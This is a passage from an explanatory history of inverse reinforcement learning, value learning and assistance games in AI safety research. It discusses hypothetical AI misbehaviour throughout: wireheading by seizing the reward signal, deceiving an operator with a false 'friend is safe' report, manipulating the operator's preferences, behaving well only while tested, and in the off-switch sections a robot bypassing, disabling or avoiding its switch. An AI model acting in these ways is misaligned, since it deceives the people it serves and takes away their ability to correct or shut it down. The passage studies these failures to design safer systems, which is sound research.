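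If the rule for P(U | h) takes any answer at face value, the drone could gain by persuading the customer to say "home" when home is nearer. *Superintelligence 21*, an early 2015 guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains how a better rule would prevent this. An ordinary reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing its owner say "friendly", and would willingly trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something else it cares about. It gains nothing by tricking the owner, because that makes the word a less reliable clue.

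Learning values depends on giving the machine the right account of what counts as evidence about them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, credits the proposal that machines should learn values to Dewey and to a 2012 paper by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt. He then works out when a machine that is still acquiring its values has reason to interfere with the process, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has none.

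*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines agents that learn from an ordinary reward signal instead of from watching people act. They treat the signal as evidence of the true utility function. An agent that maximises the signal has a motive to seize control of it, which is called wireheading. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function has no such motive, but someone has to write the function. The 2016 agents are an attempt to avoid both problems. Like the safety proposals based on IRL, they learn what to maximise and then maximise it.

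### Russell's proposal

Russell described the problem publicly before he proposed IRL as a way to solve it. In an online comment in November 2014, he argued that the main danger from AI was a system that makes good decisions in pursuit of the wrong utility function. Soares quotes his warning that when an objective depends on only some variables, a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, a robot whose objective counts only the minutes until the coffee arrives will break any number of cups to save a second, because its objective doesn't include broken cups. Russell wanted AI researchers to build intelligence that was provably aligned with human values, but his comment did not mention IRL.

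Russell discussed this in his answer to the 2015 annual question of the online magazine Edge, which asked contributors about machines that think. AI, like economics and operations research, had treated the utility function as given from outside. If a machine's decisions were excellent judged by that function, but the function was wrong, nobody blamed the machine. Russell thought we should expect machines to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works, as we expect people to. He called "a form of inverse reinforcement learning" one possibility.

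His example is a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about when coffee is desirable. Rather than coming to want coffee for itself, the robot learns the owner's values so that it can play its part in a problem that involves several participants and whose solution maximises those values.

Russell's proposal differs from the usual apprenticeship setting. Abbeel and Ng's car takes the driver's place, so it can treat the driver's reward as its own. A robot that did the same with its owner's liking for coffee would make coffee for itself. Russell's aim was also more ambitious, since he wanted the machine to learn "the broad system of human values".

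Russell did not expect this to be easy. He described people as inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and wrote that nobody yet understood how much the risk from small errors in the learned values would grow as machines made better decisions. But he saw reasons for optimism. Most of what people have written or filmed is evidence of what they do and how they judge what others do. Machines could share what they learn, and companies would need to solve the problem anyway to sell household robots and self-driving cars. He also thought a machine could start out very uncertain about human values and averse to risk, then talk with people at length and study their history and literature before doing anything serious. This proposal is closer to Dewey's drone than to the algorithms of 2000.

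IRL also appears in a research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which reprints a 2015 article that formed the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They argue that people cannot state their preferences explicitly across broad domains. Even writing a utility function for an entire body of law is far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly because laws rely on sensible people to interpret them. A very capable system trained with rewards may also try to control the reward signal. They conclude that systems should acquire values as they run, and that IRL "may offer a viable approach". The agenda describes IRL in a single sentence, as inferring the preferences of a "rational or nearly rational" actor, and then mentions alternatives with other assumptions about how people think.

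Russell sounded more confident in his 2016 slides, *AI: The Story So Far*. Under the heading "Value alignment", he described IRL as learning a value function by observing another agent's behaviour, and added, "Algorithms and theorems already in place". He called the result "probably approximately aligned learning", adapting "probably approximately correct", a standard term for a guarantee that a learner will very likely be nearly right.

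The slide doesn't name a theorem. Among the early results, Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee has the right form, but it covers the learner's policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, not the learned reward. So it does not show that a machine could learn someone's values and then pursue them safely elsewhere. On a later slide, Russell listed obstacles that the theorem leaves out, calling humans "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous".

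### The friend in hiding

Soares wrote his report in January 2015, when Russell had only just begun to recommend IRL for this purpose. He first considers teaching a machine values with examples of outcomes that people have labelled good or bad, much as one trains a system to recognise cats. But the examples might leave out something too obvious for anyone to think of including, such as dolls that imitate happy people.

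A machine could ask about such gaps if it knew which ones mattered. Soares imagines one that asks about wind patterns for the first week and differences in elevation for the second. The programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether the happy people need to have brains.

A good model of people might include the fact that they value brains more than breezes, so Soares considers a second design, which he calls "do what I mean". The machine models its operator, extracts the operator's preferences from that model and acts on them. He counts Ng and Russell's techniques of 2000 as an example. In them, an agent tries to "identify and maximize the reward function of some other agent", which means recovering the reward function and then planning with it.

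Soares then objects that people care about more than what they observe. Suppose an operator asks a machine to hide a friend who is in danger. The machine can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the money it saves on improving the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. If the machine scores outcomes by what the operator sees, abandoning the friend scores higher, because the report is the same and the operator's life is visibly better. Most people would strongly prefer that the friend be safe if they knew the facts.

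The algorithms of 2000 could not represent this difference. In an MDP the current state is visible, so what someone sees always matches what is true. The state can include whether the friend is safe, but the learner must also know when the operator is acting on a false belief, and Ng and Russell's theorem does not include beliefs. Later IRL methods that model partial observation can address some of this, although the machine still needs to work out what the operator would want with better information.

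Planning creates another difficulty for this design. If the machine's model shows that its actions can change the operator, the most efficient way to satisfy the operator's preferences may be to make them easier to satisfy. Forbidding the machine to influence the operator can't solve this, because even asking a question has some influence. Soares nevertheless thought that further work on IRL might be a good start. He regarded value learning as only one part of a safe system, but a vital one, because the other precautions can only prevent a disaster.

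### Citation and resemblance

The citations show that safety researchers drew on less of the early IRL work than the similarity of the ideas might suggest. Soares cites Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, and Russell and colleagues cite both that paper and Russell's 1998 abstract. Neither document cites Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, in which the reward was only a means to matching the expert. Safety researchers thus took up the problem of inferring what someone wants and the algorithms whose end product was a reward function, but made less use of the 2004 result.

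Hibbard in 2001 and Dewey in 2011 had already proposed the learn-then-maximise form, so AI safety researchers did not need to borrow it from IRL. As late as February 2015, *Superintelligence 21* called Dewey's paper the main work on value learning in AI safety and listed IRL only among related topics, alongside preference learning and learning from demonstration. It linked to a quadcopter that used IRL to infer what its teacher wanted. Dewey then became one of Russell's two co-authors on the research priorities, so by that point researchers from the two lines of work were writing together.

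The same two-step form can also arise independently. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use decision theory to study when an agent should reflect on its own values before choosing. They prove that under broad conditions this reflection has positive expected utility, and they summarise rational choice as "refine, then maximize". Their agent examines its own values rather than inferring someone else's from behaviour, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. It does suggest that anyone who combines uncertainty about values with expected utility is likely to arrive at two similar steps.

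Dewey's decision-theoretic formula leaves open where the probabilities P(U | h) come from, while IRL provided working procedures for scoring reward functions against recorded behaviour. IRL also had theorems and had been used to train robots. Russell's support mattered too, because he had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

On AXRP, Rohin Shah recalled the reasoning that led him to IRL when he joined Russell's research centre at Berkeley. A superintelligent system would look like a maximiser of expected utility, so the remaining task was to give it the right utility function, and IRL was a natural way to find one. In robotics, Abbeel and Ng had started with demonstrations of a task and used planning to turn them into behaviour, whereas the safety researchers assumed a powerful planner and needed a utility function for it. By the time of the interview, in December 2020, Shah no longer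 agreed with this reasoning.

### A larger job for the method

Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) gives the clearest definition of the safety version: learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, for an AI system to maximise. The function should capture "what humans care about" well enough that a more capable system can use it to make the world better than people could by themselves. Shah contrasts this with the large part of IRL research that aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance.

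Abbeel and Ng's setting and the one that safety researchers had in mind differ in almost every respect that the 2004 guarantee relies on:

| | Apprenticeship learning, 2004 | Ambitious value learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine learns | One task, such as a style of driving | Everything people care about |
| Features | A list from the designer | Unknown |
| The world | Known or simulated | The machine has to model it |
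| Check before use | A person can inspect the policies | Inspection may mislead |
| Standard of success | Match the expert | Surpass people |

The number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires grows with the number of features, which was 15 in the driving experiment. Nobody knows which features human values would require, or how many. The features also have to keep their meaning as the machine learns more about the world. Soares imagines a machine trained to make diamonds, which it measures by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing labelled "atom". Unless it can work out that its programmers meant a nucleus with six protons by "carbon", it finds no diamonds anywhere and is indifferent between almost all outcomes.

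Abbeel and Ng's loop also has to run or simulate each new policy to measure its feature totals. This is practical for a car on a simulated highway, but the only accurate way to test a policy that would reorganise a city's hospitals may be to carry it out.

Inspecting behaviour also becomes less useful. Abbeel and Ng could look at a few driving policies and pick one that drove acceptably. Soares points out that a system might know that people are observing it and would disapprove of its preferences. It could then act on those preferences only if it first passed every test, so good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence about what it prefers.

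A machine that tries to surpass the expert can do better or worse than one that matches her, depending on whether it infers her preferences correctly. The gardener prefers the greenhouse but goes to the orchard too often out of habit. An apprentice that matches her totals gets 0.44, as she does. A machine that tries to do better will go to one place every day. If it has correctly inferred that she prefers the greenhouse, it gets 0.8, but if it has mistaken her habit for a preference, it goes to the orchard and gets 0.2.

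Ambitious value learning therefore needs the correct reward, or something close to it, whereas the 2004 method did not. Attempts to infer that reward can fail badly. In an experiment that Shah described on AXRP, he and his co-authors trained a neural network to infer both a simulated person's reward function and how that person planned, using only the person's behaviour and no further assumptions. The network reproduced the behaviour, but planning with the reward it had learned scored about zero on average, as expected from a reward chosen at random in those tests.

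Shah wanted to know whether the method could specify good behaviour even in principle, so his definition sets aside many practical problems and allows unlimited computing power and data. With these, a researcher could put a person into any simulated situation, with false memories of the life that led up to it, and watch what they did. In practice, a machine might act before it had finished learning, or meet situations in which the learned function no longer applied.

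A reader objected that even in this idealised version, the experiments might not reveal one consistent utility function, because someone with different memories may become a different person with different values. Shah replied that one could start from a person as they are now and add simulated experiences without removing real memories. But he thought that if new experiences do make someone a different person with different values, any plan to have an AI maximise expected utility would fail, however the AI obtained the utility function.

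The reader then suggested that the machine learn in two stages. It would first learn how people wanted to live while they were still working out their values, perhaps in a safe place with time for philosophy and conversation. It would then learn their full utility function only from people living that way. Shah thought this might work, but pointed out that it assumes people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. This is another normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong described. The reader agreed that the assumption was not strictly true, and said they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go.

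### Objections at the time

When Shah published his definition, he said that later posts in the series would argue that the goal was hard to reach and probably the wrong one. Others had reached similar conclusions in different ways.

In an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano compares Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with a proposal of his own. He calls the expert Hugh, the part that chooses the weights Eva, and the planner Arthur. Eva looks for a rule that tells Hugh's behaviour apart from everything Arthur has tried so far, and Arthur then looks for behaviour that the rule classifies as Hugh's. Abbeel and Ng call Eva's rule a reward function. Christiano thinks the name is reasonable but prefers "classifier", because the rule only needs to pick out successful, human-like behaviour.

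This reading reveals a weakness when Arthur cannot do everything Hugh can. Suppose Hugh sometimes collects a star in a video game, and Arthur cannot learn how. Eva may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. Arthur then spends the game chasing stars and scores very few points, although he could have scored as many as Hugh by other means. Abbeel and Ng exclude this case by assuming that the planner can optimise any of the candidate rewards at least as well as the expert. Christiano proposes that Hugh look at Eva's rule, stop collecting stars and give new demonstrations that Arthur has a chance of matching.

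Christiano concludes that the 2004 method imitates the expert, can never do better and will copy every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of the mixed policy that matches the expert's totals, apart from the small margin ε, but a person may also choose from a list of policies, some of which can be better than the expert's. In the gardener's case, the list includes going to the greenhouse every day, which is worth nearly twice as much to her as her own policy. Someone has to recognise that this policy is better, so the improvement comes from human judgement rather than from the learned reward.

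Christiano also suggested that safety researchers had shown little interest in these methods because imitation seemed unable to produce anything beyond human ability, and they were worried about machines that would go far beyond it. He thought they had dismissed imitation too quickly, because the experts giving the demonstrations could use AI systems themselves and so perform far better than an unaided person. He called how far this could go "a big open question". He saw a more serious problem, which was that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way.

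In MIRI's 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues list imitating humans on difficult tasks as one of eight research areas. They also say that specifying human values will require systems that learn them from examples. Several of the other areas, such as limiting a system's side effects and having it stop once it has done well enough, are meant to help when the learned objective is wrong, so the agenda does not rely entirely on recovering the right reward.

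Another objection concerns the utility function itself, however a machine obtains it. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), draws on theorems showing that no single ranking of outcomes can satisfy several ethical principles at once, even though most people find each of them compelling. He argues that learning the ranking from people does not help, because the same conflicts will appear when a machine asks them to compare outcomes two at a time. Suppose a supervisor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible, so a learner that has to produce one must contradict at least one of these preferences. Eckersley's preferred solution is to make the system explicitly uncertain about which outcome is better.

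By 2019 many people had the impression that Russell's centre at Berkeley meant to run IRL until it found humanity's one true utility function. Shah, who was still a student there, wrote in an online discussion that year that the centre was not even investigating that plan, and that he did not expect anyone who had spent a year there to regard IRL as nearly complete. He had written his series on value learning partly to correct this impression.

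Others in the discussion replied that the impression came from Russell and his allies. In a November 2018 article, Russell had described a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences and has to "invert" human behaviour to learn them. Max Tegmark, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, had called IRL the main focus of Russell's new centre. He described the hope that an AI could watch many people in many situations, including in films and books, and eventually build an accurate model of all their preferences.

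Shah agreed that Russell's description sounded like a plan to find the one true utility function, though he did not believe it was Russell's actual plan. He thought the important part was that the machine remains uncertain about what people want. One participant objected that being uncertain about a utility function still means believing that a correct one exists. Shah answered that he meant a machine acts differently when it is still uncertain than when it treats one function as settled. Dewey's drone phones the customer only because it is uncertain, and Russell and his colleagues had by then built a formal model, the assistance game, around the same idea.

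## Learning the reward while acting: cooperative IRL and assistance games

Russell's 2015 proposal left open how a robot should behave while it is still learning what its owner wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) addressed this question with a two-player game in which a human knows the reward function and a robot doesn't. Abbeel and Russell had helped to create the methods that the paper criticised.

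They argued against the idea that a robot could watch people, learn their reward function with IRL and then act on it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a "very naive" version that people in AI safety discussed, in which the behaviour would come from a large database such as the internet.

Russell had already noted that a robot should not come to want its owner's coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this problem was easy to solve by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

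The harder problem is that IRL assumes the human acts as if the robot were not there. A robot learns very little from watching someone make a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible. It would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been left on the hotplate. The robot could also ask what a button does, or practise making coffee under the person's guidance, even if its first attempts are undrinkable. Standard IRL does not model this teaching, questioning or practice.

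### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game consists of:

- a set of world states s
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, a_H and a_R
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depend on both actions
- a set of possible reward parameters θ
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ
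- a discount factor γ

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ, which never changes. At each step both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward R. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the designer never rewards teaching or learning directly.

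In 2014 Alan Fern and colleagues described a similar problem, in which a digital assistant must work out a user's goal while helping her reach it. They treated the user as part of the environment, so their model could not represent her reasons for teaching the assistant. CIRL games later became known as assistance games, and Russell's centre at Berkeley, CHAI (2020), used that name in a progress report.

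Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state. They imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players see and gives each of them instructions. The human's instructions specify an action for every possible θ. The only thing the coordinator cannot see is θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of reward parameters. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each θ. Without this reduction, each player might have to reason about everything the other has seen, which could make the problem extremely hard.

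The robot updates this belief with Bayes' rule after seeing the human take action a in state s:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × π_H(a | s, θ)

where π_H is the human's policy. If π_H describes an expert acting alone, this update is a form of IRL.

The reduction makes the problem exponentially easier, but it can still be very hard. With four actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 4¹⁰, or about a million, instructions for the human at each step. The optimal pair also requires someone to program both players in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

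### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

The paper's main example is a two-step game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert acting alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes it is watching such an expert concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each.

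| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, making one of each brings a total of 51 and making two staples brings 92(1 − θ), so she should make one of each once θ reaches 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, she should keep doing so up to 51/92. An expert acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. This proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal even when the robot expects them. In this game, the advantage over expert demonstrations is small on average, about 0.27 on a total of 69, because for most values of θ the expert's choice is also the best one for teaching the robot.

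Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested a larger case in simulation. On a grid, a simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then started from a random position and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a point that both players knew. The researchers drew 500 sets of weights at random and compared an expert's path with an instructive one for each. The instructive path τ maximised

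φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) gives the path's feature totals, φ_θ gives the average totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up. The teacher thus chooses a path with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching in mind.

In one illustrated case, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive path visited both areas of high reward. Over all 500 sets of weights, the instructive paths reduced the reward lost by planning with the inferred weights, the error in those weights, and the error in the behaviour they predicted. The differences were consistent (F statistics above 962, p < 0.0001), but these statistics don't measure how large they were. The teacher was a program that knew how the robot learned, which a real person would have to guess.

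A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the robot expected the human to be. The robot lost the least reward when it expected an intermediate level of reliability. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, many different rewards explain the same path.

Both the office game and the grid have a learning phase followed by a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and learns nothing more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in deployment the robot should plan for the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. This version of CIRL therefore keeps the recover-then-plan structure, but the robot recovers a belief over reward functions instead of a single one, and the human chooses her demonstrations to inform it. If the robot in the three-room example gives equal probability to (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5,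 1, 0), it plans for (0.25, 1, 0.25). If somebody then locks B, the robot has no reason to prefer A to C and can no longer ask the human.

### Baking a pie before choosing the filling

The general game allows the robot to learn and act throughout. Rohin Shah and his co-authors explain the advantages of this in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, and Shah also described the argument on the podcast TalkRL. A reward learner has separate modules for learning the reward and acting on it. An assistant does both with a single policy, so it can plan now for what it expects to learn later.

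In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be contacted. The robot doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs the same crust. Suppose it gives apple a probability of 0.5, blueberry 0.3 and cherry 0.2. Alice will be home in an hour. The crust takes an hour to make, and filling and baking the pie take another. The right pie is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, and each hour that Alice waits at home subtracts 2.

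| Plan | Chance of the right filling | Alice waits | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake an apple pie now | 0.5 | 1 hour | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Ask when she gets home, then start | 1 | 2 hours | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Make the crust, ask, then fill it | 1 | 1 hour | 10 − 2 = 8 |

A system that finishes learning before it acts can follow either of the first two plans. The third requires it to act, learn and act again, and making the crust first makes sense only because the robot expects an answer. Alternating between the two modules, say with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, gives the same result only if a learning period happens to fall between the crust and the filling, when Alice is already home. Otherwise the acting module, which does not account for future answers, puts in the apples.

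Like Dewey's drone, an assistant also values an answer by how much it is likely to improve what the assistant does. The question about the filling raises the value of the best plan from 3 to 8, so it is worth asking if the asking itself takes away less than 5. A robot whose only task is to learn Alice's reward function might also ask where she would like to hide if Martians invaded, because her answer is part of that function. An assistant can leave that question until an invasion seems likely.

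The assistant can sometimes help without asking. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away, whereas an assistant using classical IRL would watch the whole task and help the next time.

Assistance is the same problem as reward learning if all the communication happens before any action. Shah et al. describe what an ideal assistant would do, but not how to compute it. An exact solution must track every reward function that Alice might have, which is impractical except in small problems.

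### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

Assistance games interested safety researchers partly because of what they imply about shutting a machine down. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, since, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered a robot with a plan that is worth U to a human. She knows U and the robot does not. It has three options:

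- carry out the plan at once, bypassing her, which is worth U
- propose the plan and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which is never less than either the expected value of U or 0. If the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. The robot gains from the human's decision because it depends on U. If the switch went off at random, regardless of U, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options.

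Suppose the plan either helps the human by 10 or harms her by 20:

| Robot's probability of harm | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the human makes the wrong decision equally often whether the plan is good or bad. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan does better to bypass a human who is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. Sometimes we would want the robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

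They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to U. When Δ is negative, the robot bypasses her or switches itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyzes a version where the human sends the machine messages about her preferences. It also finds that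 the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot would then be useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more plans to choose from.

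### When the robot has learned too much, or the wrong thing

The robot has an incentive to wait only as long as it expects to learn something from the human's decision. As it gathers evidence, it moves down the table. Once it has learned all it can, it treats her pressing the switch as a mistake, even if it is still unsure about things her decision cannot clear up.

This is harmless if the robot has learned the right reward, but a wrong model of how people choose can make it confident in a wrong one. The switch would then stop working when people most need it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot has other sources, it may have reason to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

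*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have the same effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. That robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it always takes that action, whatever the human recommends. The result is a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of games, which averages 2.5 per game and is enough to make the expected payoff negative.

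Adding an off switch doesn't help. Whether θ is 0 or 1, the faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth more than shutting down, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. If the programmer instead makes the robot obey the switch automatically, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This earns her 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it will, and the losses return.

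The theorems about the off switch don't cover this robot, because they assume its beliefs are correct. A defender could reply that the robot should also have been uncertain about the sign. Carey answers that nobody can compute with every possible reward function, so designers will use approximations, and some of those will contain errors. An off switch is supposed to work when everything else has failed, so Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, verified part of the system.

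Hadfield-Menell and others addressed a narrower kind of error with inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell discussed on AXRP. It treats a designer's written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment they had in mind. Suppose someone writes (0, 1, 0) for the three rooms after testing a robot only with B open. The true reward could be (0.9, 1, −1), because both rewards produce the same behaviour while B is open. If B closes, the robot should remain uncertain about A and C instead of taking the two zeros literally, and it can ask or act cautiously. The method could still fail if Carey's sign error were in the code that interprets the evidence.

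Wrong assumptions about the human can also cause problems in ordinary assistance. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still finding out what they like. In simulations, an assistant that ignored this could leave them worse off than having no assistant. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) considers humans who see only part of the world. If they make Boltzmann-type errors, the assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what they see.

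### Larger games

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in toy problems, typically with about ten possible reward functions or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, worked with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint. Their shared reward rises by 1 for each correct change to a block and falls by 1 for each wrong one.

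Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with improvements to PPO, the assistant built only 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that PPO had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy signal.

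AssistanceZero separates inferring the reward from planning, as early inverse reinforcement learning did, but it does both throughout the game. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by simulating possible moves. A neural network reads the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, updating these predictions as the human acts. A search procedure then uses them to simulate the results of different actions. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

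The simulated human had to resemble a real one. Building alone, real people finished 42 per cent of a house in five minutes. Models that planned for maximum reward finished at least 96 per cent, while a behavioural clone trained on all the recorded human actions finished 17 per cent. A model that combined cloning with planning finished 44 per cent, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant. They compared this assistant with one that predicts what the human will do next, as a code-completion tool does, and with a version of that predictor further trained to imitate an expert human assistant:

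| Assistant | Human's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predictor | 240 | 2% |
| Imitator | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke one misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones. The imitator had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, which weakens the comparison with it. The task also suits the method, because training used a collection of houses whose blueprints the program could check, and nobody has a comparable collection of human values.

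Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had accomplished it. Developers usually train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which can reward answers that only look good. In the proposed game, fooling the user would bring no reward unless it also fooled the judge.

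Two theoretical papers from 2026 clarified which assistance games a computer can solve efficiently. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an exact solution for a class of games in which one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a human and an assistant who improve their policies over repeated games. Its algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

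*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method for language models that needs no further training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better the assistant would do with each answer. As in the pie example, it asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking, but it plans only one exchange ahead.

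In a household planning test with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of their preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered first and waited for the correction. General-purpose reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

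## Later methods that keep, merge or drop the reward step

Assistance games remain mostly a research subject. The methods that researchers and companies later used at scale came partly from attempts to fix the 2004 algorithm and partly from work on learning from people's judgements. These methods differ in whether they produce a separate reward function and whether planning happens during or after learning.

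### Maximum entropy

Abbeel and Ng's learner can match an expert's feature totals in many ways, and nothing in the method favours one over another. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing. Among all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature counts, they take the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. When actions have certain outcomes, it has this form:

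P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

Here f lists the path's feature counts, θ lists the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product θ · f is the path's total reward. Paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

To find the weights, the learner maximises the probability of the recorded paths. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change θ, is

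f̃ − Σ P(path | θ) f, summing over paths

where f̃ is the expert's average counts. The sum is what the current weights predict. If the expert does more of something than the weights predict, its weight goes up. The process stops when the two sets of counts agree, and at that point the learner has the same guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's.

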